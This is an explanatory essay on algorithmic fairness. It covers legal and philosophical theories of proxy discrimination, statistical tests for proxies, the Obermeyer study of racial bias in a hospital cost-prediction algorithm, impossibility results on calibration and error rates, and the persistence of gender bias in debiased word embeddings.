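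In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020) think a program will almost inevitably move from one proxy to the next when the law forbids using a predictive trait and no permitted data can capture the same information more directly. If a company withholds the most intuitive proxies, the program will find less intuitive ones. Prince and Schwarcz argue that people seldom discriminate by proxy unintentionally, and that a reviewer can usually prevent it by checking for obvious stand-ins such as zip code. But few reviewers would think to check nine facts about phones and shopping.

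Recording applicants' race would let the lender look for bias, but it would also let the lender use race in decisions. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone (2019) describes the paradox that a decision-maker must ignore race to avoid treating people differently because of it, but must consider race to avoid unequal results. As a technical response, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) propose dividing the work in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*. One party with access to the sensitive attribute deliberately builds a proxy for it from other features. Others can then use the proxy to train a fair model without seeing the attribute.

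### Three theories of proxies

Whether the lender is using district as a proxy depends on which theory of proxies we accept.

Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination statistically, as a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the decision-maker "at least in part" because it does so. Their example is a life insurer whose program charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants. Among people with the same genetic risk, membership would probably stop predicting claims, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if the higher prices fall mainly on African Americans, because membership would still predict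 claims among people of the same race.

The same test distinguishes our two worlds. In the district world, members of A repay 90 per cent of the time in North and 70 per cent in South, so district still predicts repayment within the group and is not a proxy. In the group world, members of A repay equally often in both districts. District is a proxy there because it doesn't improve the prediction once we know an applicant's group.

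Hellman objects that the theory misses a case she calls Unintentional Redlining. A bank's program, trained without racial labels, uses zip code to predict repayment and disproportionately excludes Black and Latino borrowers. Zip code reflects wealth and income as well as race, so it would still predict repayment among people of the same race. Many people would nonetheless call it a proxy for race.

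This objection depends on a stricter version of the theory than the one proposed. In a world halfway between our two, district and group both matter, and the difference between North and South within each group is 10 points instead of 20. Half of district's usefulness to the lender then comes from its link with group. That makes district a proxy if its usefulness has to come "at least in part" from that link, but not if it has to come entirely from it. Real zip codes are probably somewhere in between as well.

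Johnson offers an explanatory theory of proxies, arguing that a feature can be about a group even if nobody planned it. The paper's title, *Proxies Aren't Intentional; They're Intentional*, uses "intentional" first in its everyday sense of deliberate and then in its philosophical sense of being about something, as a map is about a place. As Hellman reports the theory, a feature is a proxy for a group if the reason it picks out the people it does traces back to acts of discrimination against that group. Zip code counts as a proxy in Unintentional Redlining because past discrimination plausibly explains who lives where.

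To judge whether our lender is using district as a proxy, an auditor would need historical evidence of how people came to live where they do, because neither the repayment figures nor a record of each applicant's group would settle the question. District may be a proxy in both worlds if landlords once kept members of B out of North, but it is a proxy in neither if people came to live apart for reasons unrelated to discrimination.

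Under Johnson's theory, district could count as a proxy for B even if the two are no longer correlated. Suppose families have since moved, so that each district is now half A and half B, but South is still poor because of how landlords and banks once treated B. The lender would now approve the two groups equally often, and an outcome test would find no disparity, but district could still be a proxy because of that history. Some readers will think this goes too far, since the rule no longer disadvantages B more than A.

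Hellman objects that the theory probably leaves out the Facebook group. She uses a simpler version of the example, a support group for people with a particular genetic disease. These people would seek each other's company even in a society that had never discriminated against them. But Johnson summarizes the criterion more broadly, saying that a program reasons on the basis of a protected class when the class explains why the program picks out the individuals it does. The disease does explain why the program picks out members of the group. So whether the theory covers the group depends on whether the explanation has to begin with discrimination.

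American constitutional law contains an intentional theory, on which one trait is a proxy for another only if someone chose it because the two are correlated. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs. The military excluded women from most positions at the time, and 97.7 per cent of veterans were men. The Court held that the law discriminated by sex only if the legislature had adopted the preference "because of" its effect on women, and not merely despite it. Firms that once refused to serve Black neighbourhoods in order to avoid Black customers were using neighbourhood as a proxy for race in this sense. The theory would not count district as a proxy if our lender chose it only to predict repayment, and Hellman notes that hardly any machine learning program would meet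 the theory's condition.

| Is the feature a proxy? | Statistical theory | Explanatory theory | Intentional theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| District, in the district world | No | Only if discrimination shaped who lives where | No |
| District, in the group world | Yes | Only if discrimination shaped who lives where | No |
| Facebook support group | Yes | Probably not, on Hellman's reading | No |
| Zip code in Unintentional Redlining | Not on Hellman's reading; perhaps if "in part" is enough | Yes | No |

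### Hellman's argument about what the word is for

Hellman thinks examples like these cannot show which theory is correct. Each theory matches one way people use the word "proxy", and there is no object in the world to check them against. She suspects that when readers consider the Facebook group, they are really asking whether the law should treat pricing by membership like pricing by genetic test. She finds the same thing in Johnson's method, which treats the feeling that a case is morally dubious as a sign that it involves a proxy.

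She proposes asking the moral question openly. A feature is a proxy, in the sense that matters, if we should judge decisions based on it as we would judge decisions based on the attribute itself. Those decisions may still be permissible, but they need an equally strong justification.

What counts as a proxy varies with context. In voting, a club member named Sarah who cannot attend a meeting can make Paul her proxy by signing a form, however similar or different they are. If the club's president chose someone to vote in Sarah's place, that person would not be Sarah's proxy in any sense that respects the purpose of voting. Hellman argues that to decide what counts as a proxy in discrimination, we similarly need to know what discrimination is and why some attributes have special protection.

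She contrasts two views of what discrimination is. Suppose Jack hires Jane, who is white, over Jamal, who is Black. Jack sincerely rejects race as a consideration, but Jamal's race unconsciously makes Jamal seem less qualified to him. On the first view, discriminating means taking race as one's reason, so Jack has not discriminated. Only the intentional theory of proxies can then be right, and a program that has no reasons of its own would almost never use a proxy. On the second view, Jack has discriminated because race caused his decision, and all three theories remain possible.

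Hellman prefers the causal view. She holds that some attributes have special protection because treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than treating them differently by, say, the first letter of their surname. On her view, a feature is therefore a proxy if it has a causal link to the attribute and its use sends a similar message. A program that marks down graduates of women's colleges, as Amazon's did, is using a proxy for sex. Zip code is less clear, but she finds it plausible that it is a proxy for race because many people associate lending exclusions by area with race. A university that prefers applicants whose parents lack degrees in order to admit more Black and Latino students is not using a proxy for race in her sense, even though it chose the criterion because it correlates with race.

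Other accounts of why the law protects an attribute would lead to different conclusions. Prince and Schwarcz list sharing risk across society among the aims of such laws. If a ban on genetic pricing exists so that nobody pays more for having unlucky genes, then basing prices on membership of a support group defeats the ban's purpose, whatever message people take from the price.

Hellman's own account seems least helpful where the proxy is hardest to see. The nine facts about phones and shopping sort applicants by group more accurately than district does, but using them would send no message that anyone could recognise, so on her account they would probably not be a proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) describes similar reasoning by the legal scholars Alexander and Cole, who point out that a covert proxy cannot reinforce hostile attitudes and hesitate to condemn one that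 nobody has discovered. But excusing undiscovered proxies would give companies a reason not to examine their programs, as Grimmelmann and Westreich warn in the same debate.

District may also be part of what membership of the group consists in, rather than a stand-in for it. The philosopher Lily Hu argues that some of the correlations a program finds with being Black reveal social facts that define the category. Hellman compares the case to that of an employer who refuses to hire anyone in a wheelchair. Using a wheelchair might be a proxy for disability or an aspect of it. On her approach we need not decide which, because the refusal calls for the same justification either way.

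### Measuring capacity and use

Computer scientists have looked for definitions that an auditor can apply to data. Tschantz breaks these definitions down into elements. The most basic is capacity, which is how accurately the feature can recreate the attribute. Use means that the feature helps to produce the decision, and impact means that decisions end up correlated with the attribute. The lender's rule has all three, to the same degree in both worlds. A guess at an applicant's group from their district would be right 80 per cent of the time, a move from North to South would turn an approval into a rejection, and the approval rate is 80 per cent for one group and 20 per cent for the other.

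In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) propose tests for European law based on capacity and use. Tschantz's examples show how much the details matter. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele is correlated with race, but if a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia, it would be odd to accuse the doctor of using a proxy for race.

One stricter definition, by Datta and colleagues, requires the feature and the attribute to predict each other. In a gym with separate locker rooms, a locker number reveals a person's sex but can't be predicted from it. The number is therefore not itself a proxy, though a program can derive one from it. Another definition requires the attribute to be a possible cause of the feature. This excludes the case of an employer who wants workers with low healthcare costs and hires people willing to gather shopping carts. Good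 health explains both the willingness and the low costs, and neither causes the other.

To tell the two worlds apart, an auditor has to find out why the program uses district. Tschantz describes one way to do this, which is to train the program on data in which district no longer predicts group. Suppose the data include 250 members of each group in each district. In the district world, the repayment rate would still be 90 per cent in North and 70 per cent in the other district, so the program would still favour North. In the group world, the rate would be 80 per cent in both districts, so the program would favour neither.

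Another method is to fit the model twice, with and without group. In the district world, living in North adds 20 points to the predicted repayment rate both times. In the group world, it adds 20 points when group is left out and nothing when group is included, which shows that district was standing in for group. Both methods need data on group, though only for the audit. The comparison can also mislead, because some algorithms split the weight between two features that predict equally well, which makes each look like a proxy for the other.

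Kilbertus, Hardt and colleagues (2017) argue that no criterion based only on the statistical relations between the protected attribute, features, decisions and outcomes can settle questions of fairness conclusively. In the district world, for instance, even full records would not show whether living in South makes it harder to repay or whether people who are short of money end up living there.

Sharma sets aside why a feature predicts the outcome and measures capacity alone. He divides the feature's values into regions, finds the region where members of a group make up the largest share, and flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold

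*T* = *kπ* / (1 − *π* + *kπ*),

where *π* is the group's share of all applicants. The number *k*, known as a Bayes factor, is how many times more common the region must be among members of the group than among everyone else. In our example 80 per cent of B and 20 per cent of A live in South, so the factor is 4. If the lender sets *k* at 19, as Sharma does for illustration, the threshold is 95 per cent, and district passes because members of B are only 80 per cent of the applicants in South. If it sets *k* at 3, the threshold is 75 per cent and district fails. The company has to choose *k* for itself.

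Fixing *k* instead of the share makes the test equally strict for small and large groups. A rule that flagged any region where a group had a 95 per cent share would require a *k* of 19 for a group that makes up half the applicants, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3 per cent.

Looking for the most revealing region also finds proxies that can't be seen in averages. In one simulation, Sharma concentrated a group in a narrow band of a feature's values. At the strongest setting, the group made up 91 per cent of the most revealing region, although the ordinary correlation between feature and group was 0.02. In a widely used census dataset, Sharma's test flagged birth in China, India or Vietnam as a sign of being Asian or Pacific Islander. Mutual information, a common measure of association, ranked birth in the United States as a stronger sign than birth in those countries.

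A drawback of this approach is that it cannot distinguish the district world from the group world. A Federal Reserve definition that Sharma cites would distinguish them, because it counts a feature as a proxy only if the feature predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. Sharma considers that definition insufficient in practice because it requires outcome data and ties the result to one prediction task.

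Sharma also proposes adjusting a feature that fails instead of deleting it. A second program uses each person's other features to change the value of the failing one, so that it reveals less about the person's group. He tried this on a model that predicts whether Californians earn more than $50,000, where little schooling was a sign that someone belonged to the census category "some other race". Removing the education feature lowered the chance that the model would rank a random high earner above a random low earner from 0.896 to 0.887. At one setting, the adjusted feature kept about three-quarters of what education added to the model, while the category's share of the most revealing region fell from 29 to 16 per cent.

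The test and the adjustment both deal with one feature at a time. Each of our nine facts has a factor of only 1.9 and would pass the test with *k* set to 3, but together they have a factor of 4.8 and reveal more about race than district does. Adjusting district would not stop the program from combining them.

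## A hospital program that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals have used a program to choose patients for extra care. Its label was the cost of a patient's care, but hospitals treated its scores as a measure of how much care the patient needed. The problem was therefore in the label. The lender's problem was in its features, and nobody doubted that repayment was the right thing to predict. The hospital program did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients.

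The extra care includes dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments for people with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to ration them. By industry estimates, such programs score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outside researchers can rarely examine this software, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had one program's scores, inputs and label, and the later health records of the people it scored.

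### Equal scores, unequal illness

The records came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The program used each patient's insurance claims data from one year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically selected patients for the extra care if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

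A cost score is calibrated if patients predicted to cost $5,000 do cost about $5,000 on average. By this standard, the program treated Black and white patients almost identically. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Black patients were, however, sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26 per cent more than the white patients' 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings confirmed the gap, showing that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

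Both comparisons can be true because hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that a Black patient cost $1,801 less a year than a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poverty can still make it hard to reach a clinic or take time off work. Distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices may also contribute. In one randomised trial that the study cites, Black patients took up more preventive care when they saw a Black doctor. A program that predicts cost accurately will reproduce the gap in spending, whatever its causes.

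Reading the program would have shown that it predicted cost and ignored race. The encoded part of the bias was the link between race, illness and spending in the claims data. A paired test could not have changed a patient's race, because the program had no field for it. A simple outcome test would have made the program look generous to Black patients, who made up about 12 per cent of the sample and almost 18 per cent of those above the automatic threshold. That test would have missed that Black patients were sicker, with 1.9 active conditions on average compared with 1.2 for white patients. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the illnesses of people with the same score.

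Doctors did little to correct the program's fault. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. A random choice among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness from the same score bands would have given 26.9 per cent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests why doctors might miss such a fault. They see a program's outputs one patient at a time and cannot judge its calibration across a population.

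### Three labels for the same records

The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation. The researchers compared a white patient above the 97th percentile with a Black patient below it, swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the rise to a change of label, but the effect was smaller when Obermeyer and colleagues did change the label. One reason is that the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real program must predict.

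To test the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same kinds of claims data, again without race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all patients' costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
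|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models is best at predicting the label it was trained to predict, so comparing their accuracy doesn't identify a single best model. The differences in accuracy are modest, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

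The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Replacing cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The features and training method stayed the same. Unlike Amazon's engineers, the researchers could measure how much bias remained, because they had a separate record of illness.

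What happened to patients is less clear. Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, identifies the program as Optum's and reports that the company called the study's conclusions "misleading" on the grounds that hospitals use much more than cost to select patients. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the program or provide evidence against the study. Milliman (2020), another vendor of risk scores, began to test its own models for the same bias. There seems to be no public account of which label Optum's program uses today, so the remedy that produced the 84 per cent in a trial may never have been used in a hospital.

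### Calibrated scores with unequal errors

Even with a perfect label, a program can be calibrated for two groups and make very different errors in each. Suppose a program scores 100 older and 100 younger patients on their risk of serious illness in the coming year. Half the older patients and a fifth of the younger ones will become ill. The program gives everyone a risk of either 60 or 10 per cent, and the hospital offers help to those at 60.

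| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score of 60% | 80, of whom 48 become ill | 20, of whom 12 become ill |
| Risk score of 10% | 20, of whom 2 become ill | 80, of whom 8 become ill |
| Ill patients whom the hospital misses | 2 of 50 (4%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Healthy patients who get an offer | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The scores are exactly right in both groups, yet an ill younger patient is ten times as likely to go without help. The reason is the difference in base rates, meaning how common the outcome is in each group. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *v* the share of people with high scores who become ill, and *m* the share of ill people whom the hospital misses. Then a fraction *p*(1 − *m*) of the group is ill and has a high score. For every *v* such people there are 1 − *v* healthy people with a high score, so the share of healthy people who get an offer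 is

*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − *m*).

If two groups have the same *v* and the same *m* but different base rates, *f* has to differ, unless the program gives no healthy person a high score or misses everyone who is ill. The hospital could equalise one kind of error by using a separate threshold for each group, but it would then treat patients with the same risk differently depending on their group.

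Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a general version of this result in 2016, and Chouldechova reached a related one in the same year. Johnson summarises the three conditions in the first proof: scores should be calibrated in each group, the average score of people who have the outcome should be the same in each group, and so should the average score of people who do not. No score can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The example fails the second condition, because the average score of ill patients is 58 per cent if they are older and 40 per cent if they are younger. The proof also applies to scores that people assign.

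A dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, made the conflict famous. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, its maker, replied that the scores were calibrated. These claims could both be true. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) add in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that neither standard prevents a program from preserving a bias in the label. If police are quicker to decide that members of a minority have broken parole, a program that predicts those decisions can repeat the unfairness even if its scores are calibrated or its error rates are equal.

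Equalising errors can also harm people. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, examine a program that recommends lung scans to people with at least a 2 per cent risk of cancer. Among people with lung cancer, it misses 10 per cent of those who are Black, 13 per cent of those who are white, 28 per cent of those who are Asian and 44 per cent of those who are Hispanic. To miss about 15 per cent in every group, doctors would have to scan Hispanic people at a risk of 1.1 per cent and Black people only at 2.3 per cent. Many Hispanic people would then undergo scans likely to do them more harm than good, and some Black people would lose scans likely to help them. The argument is persuasive if the risk estimates are right and the benefits of a scan start to outweigh its harms at 2 per cent. It does not support calibrating a program to the wrong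 label, and Coots and colleagues themselves treat the hospital program as a case of biased labels.

### Does avoiding proxies cost accuracy?

Johnson thinks people who try to avoid proxies face a dilemma. In an unequal society, the best available evidence about a person often correlates with a sensitive attribute, so ignoring it tends to make judgments less accurate.

Johnson's example is a philosophy department that removes names from job applications and ranks candidates by their publications. Women make up about 25 per cent of philosophy faculty but write only 14 to 16 per cent of published papers. If faculty wrote all the papers, the average woman would publish about half as many as the average man. The ranking therefore puts women at a disadvantage even without names. If the department ignores publications, it loses a good guide to who will succeed by the profession's usual standards,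 and she doubts that other criteria would avoid the problem.

How much the department loses depends on what it wants to know. If it wants the best philosophers, and women find it harder to publish than equally able men, then counting papers underrates women, much as counting costs underrated how ill Black patients were. Having several people read anonymous samples of the candidates' work might be fairer and more accurate. But if the department wants whoever will publish most under present conditions, past publications are probably a good guide, and ignoring them would make its predictions less accurate. Johnson anticipates part of this reply in a footnote, where she accepts that standards such as those for tenure may already contain the inequality but thinks any replacement would bring value judgments of its own.

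The hospital study is only a partial answer to Johnson's dilemma. The model that predicted chronic conditions found more illness and selected more Black patients than the model that predicted cost, so a fairer result need not be less accurate. However, both models used the same claims data, including any proxies for race. The researchers changed only what the model predicted, whereas Johnson's dilemma is about giving up evidence.

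Other work suggests that the dilemma applies fully only to programs that are already as accurate as their data allow. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, used the hospital data to test whether a better program exists. Their method searches for an alternative in part of the data, then checks on the rest whether its gains in fairness and accuracy are larger than chance would produce. They repeat this with different divisions of the data, so that an analyst cannot report only the most favorable one. They found that large gains in fairness were possible without any loss of accuracy. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, report a similar result for the formula that adjusts Medicare payments for patients' expected costs. Using data on 4.4 million people, they met targets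 for fair spending on racial and ethnic minorities without worsening the payment system's overall fit.

Removing a sensitive attribute from a formula can also remove useful evidence. According to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a growing number of medical specialties have moved away from formulas that use race itself, rather than a proxy for it. Coots and colleagues describe the example of kidney function, which doctors usually estimate from a blood test. Older formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate than others with the same test result. Many hospitals dropped the adjustment and reported the estimate for white patients to everyone, which typically made Black patients' kidneys look worse than they were and may have led to wrong diagnoses. Researchers later developed a better formula that adds a second blood marker, cystatin C. It does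 not use race and is roughly calibrated for both groups.

A loss of accuracy can also matter less than it seems. Coots and colleagues trained two models to predict diabetes from age and body mass index, one with race and one without. The model without race underestimated the risk for Asian people and overestimated it for white people. Yet 94 per cent of people got the same advice about screening from both models, and most of the others were so close to the threshold that screening would have made little difference to them. Using race improved the result by only 0.2 per cent on a simple measure of costs and benefits. That measure leaves out the risk of stigma, which might outweigh the gain.

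### Who chooses the label

Predicting cost was normal practice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used programs, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, because the extra care is partly meant to save money. But the care works mainly by preventing emergencies, which is a reason to predict avoidable cost instead, and by managing chronic illness, which is a reason to predict the number of chronic conditions. Ideally, a hospital would predict how much each patient would benefit from the extra care. That is much harder, because it requires estimating how the same patient would fare with and without the care.

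Illness can also be a biased label if it is measured by counting diagnoses, because people who seldom see a doctor will look healthier than they are. Coots and colleagues point out that a model trained on past diabetes diagnoses may underestimate the risk in groups with less access to care. A blood test for everyone in the training data would avoid this problem, but few hospitals have such data for every condition.

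No calculation can settle the choice of label, because accuracy can only be measured against a label. Auerbach and colleagues' method requires the analyst to supply the true outcome. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, come closer to automating the decision. They estimate how many records a model needs to learn the patterns in each group's data, and prefer the label for which the groups differ least. Among high-risk patients, the estimates for Black and white patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the label was total cost, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero when the label was chronic conditions. The method needed only 1,024 records and could give a developer an early warning. But it assumes that a good label makes high-risk patients in the two groups alike,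 and it might miss a label that was wrong in the same way for both groups.

Someone therefore has to decide what the places are for. In practice the developer decides first, and a hospital accepts that decision when it buys the program. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that before this program went into use, the developer and the hospital should have checked, under independent audit, what predicted cost measured and for whom. The hospital should then have reported regularly who enrolled, because equal offers can lead to unequal enrolment. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, gives hospital leaders the main responsibility because they decide what to buy and monitor. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, would also involve the people a program is likely to affect, who may know things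 about its purpose and history that the developers do not.

American regulators have some power over these choices. *SDOH Data as Health Care Data* describes a Biden administration rule against discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. Litigation and administrative changes have left the future of such protections uncertain, and Runquist describes federal requirements as narrowing. For now, if a hospital wants a check on whether a label means the same thing for all its patients, it may have to insist on one.

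## Word vectors that kept their gender bias after it was removed

In the hospital case, researchers could check a new label against a separate record of patients' illnesses. Computer scientists had a weaker check when they tried in 2016 to remove gender bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software. They defined a word's bias as one component of its list and subtracted that component, so the bias was zero by their definition. In 2019, two other researchers showed that the lists still separated stereotypically female words from stereotypically male ones nearly as well as before.

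### Words as lists of numbers

A word embedding gives each word a vector, typically a list of about 300 numbers. A program learns the vectors from a large collection of text by recording which words occur near each other, and it gives similar vectors to words that occur near the same words. The vectors for "coffee" and "tea" are close together because both words occur near "cup" and "drink", even if they seldom appear in the same sentence.

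The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length 1, the cosine equals the dot product, which you get by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. "Man" minus "woman" is roughly equal to "king" minus "queen", so a program can solve analogies by adding and subtracting vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that the same arithmetic, applied to vectors learned from Google News articles, produced the stereotype in the title of their paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*

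No programmer wrote that stereotype down, and reading the vectors would not reveal it, because none of the 300 positions has a label. Counting phrases in the source text can also mislead. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention what they find unusual. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to female words, because it depends on all the words that appear near "nurse" in the text.

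Such a bias could affect people through any software that uses the vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine ranking computer science students' web pages that are identical except for the students' names. If "John" is closer than "Mary" to words about computing, John's page will rank higher.

### A test of association

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted a psychological test that infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words. Their word-embedding association test, or WEAT, uses cosines instead of reaction times. To find out whether an embedding links men with careers and women with family, it takes eight male names, eight female names, a set *A* of career words and a set *B* of family words. Each name *w* gets a score:

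*s*(*w*) = average cosine of *w* with the words in *A* − average cosine of *w* with the words in *B*.

The effect size compares the two sets of names:

*d* = (average *s* of male names − average *s* of female names) / standard deviation of *s* over all 16 names.

It cannot exceed 2. To test whether chance could explain a result, the researchers split the same names into two equal groups in other ways and counted how often the difference was larger. They used vectors that the makers of GloVe, a widely used embedding method, had trained on 840 billion words of web text.

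| Words compared | Association found | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.50 |
| European-American and African-American names | European-American names with pleasant words, African-American names with unpleasant ones | 1.41 |
| Male and female names | Male names with career, female names with family | 1.81 |
| Mathematics and arts words | Mathematics with male terms, arts with female terms | 1.06 |
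| Science and arts words | Science with male terms, arts with female terms | 1.24 |

Caliskan and colleagues found every association they looked for. They warn that the sizes of these associations can't be compared with those from human studies, because the variation is between words rather than people. In a 2016 draft of the paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, they describe how the result for names could matter in practice. If a simple program judged whether a film review was favourable by adding up how pleasant its words are, replacing a European-American name with an African-American one would lower the review's score.

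Part of what the vectors encode is true. Using a related measure across 50 occupations, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how strongly an occupation's vector was associated with women and the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States. This accuracy makes the bias harder to judge, as accurate records of an unequal society did in Johnson's example. Bolukbasi and colleagues consider the objection that we should correct society instead of the vectors. They answer that software can amplify a stereotype as well as reflect it, and they recommend neutral vectors wherever possible.

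### Subtracting the gender direction

To make the vectors neutral, Bolukbasi and colleagues first needed a measure of gender for any word. They took ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and calculated the direction *g*, scaled to length 1, that best summarised the ten differences. The dot product *w*·*g*, where *w* is a word's vector, measures how far the word leans towards female or male. Over 327 occupations, the average lean was 0.08, ignoring whether it was towards female or male.

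For every word that is not gendered by definition, as "mother" is, the remedy replaces the vector *w* with

*w*′ = *w* − (*w*·*g*)*g*.

The new vector's lean is *w*·*g* − (*w*·*g*)(*g*·*g*), which is zero because *g*·*g* = 1. The procedure then rescales the vector to length 1. It also adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both.

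An invented example with three numbers per word shows what this achieves. Let *g* be (1, 0, 0), so the first number is the word's lean.

| Word | Original vector | After subtraction | Cosine with "nurse", before | Cosine with "nurse", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.48, 0.64) | 1 | 1 |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| engineer | (−0.6, −0.48, 0.64) | (0, −0.48, 0.64) | −0.18 | 0.28 |
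| captain | (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.64, 0.48) | −0.36 | 0 |

All four words now have a lean of zero, but "receptionist" is still by far the closest word to "nurse", and the second number still separates the two stereotypically female jobs from the two stereotypically male ones. In a real embedding, a number like this might reflect how often a job appears near words about caring or machinery. Subtracting *g* doesn't change this number because it is unrelated to *g*.

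The remedy did well on the tests that Bolukbasi and colleagues ran. Most crowd workers judged 19 per cent of the embedding's top 150 analogies for "she" and "he" to be stereotyped before the correction, and 6 per cent after it. For the female counterpart of "doctor", the original embedding gave "nurse" and the corrected one gave "physician". Scores on standard tests of the vectors' quality hardly changed.

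Bolukbasi and colleagues also knew that gender could affect how close neutral words are to each other, which they called indirect bias. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and they concluded that gender accounted for 67 per cent of its similarity to "softball". The subtraction moved "receptionist" out of the five occupations nearest to "softball", although "bookkeeper" stayed among them. They had no independent standard for judging how much indirect bias remained in the embedding as a whole.

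### What the subtraction left in place

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured the gender bias that remained after correction. They took each word's gender lean in the original vectors as a measure of its stereotype, then tested whether that lean could be recovered from the corrected vectors. They excluded words that are gendered by definition.

First they took the 500 most female and 500 most male words and had an algorithm divide them into two clusters by closeness alone. Then they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words and had it predict the original lean of 4,000 others. Finally they counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated that count with the word's original lean. They ran the same tests on a second remedy, by Zhao and colleagues, which trains new vectors so that most information about gender collects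 in the last number of each vector, and then drops that number.

| Test | Before subtraction | After subtraction | Ordinary GloVe | Zhao and colleagues' vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier's accuracy on new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of lean with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
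| Correlation of lean with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would be right about half the time in the first two tests. WEAT also showed that male names were still linked with careers and female names with the arts. Gonen and Goldberg used names because both remedies worked well on words such as "girl" and "brother". An auditor who tested only those words could have missed the problem.

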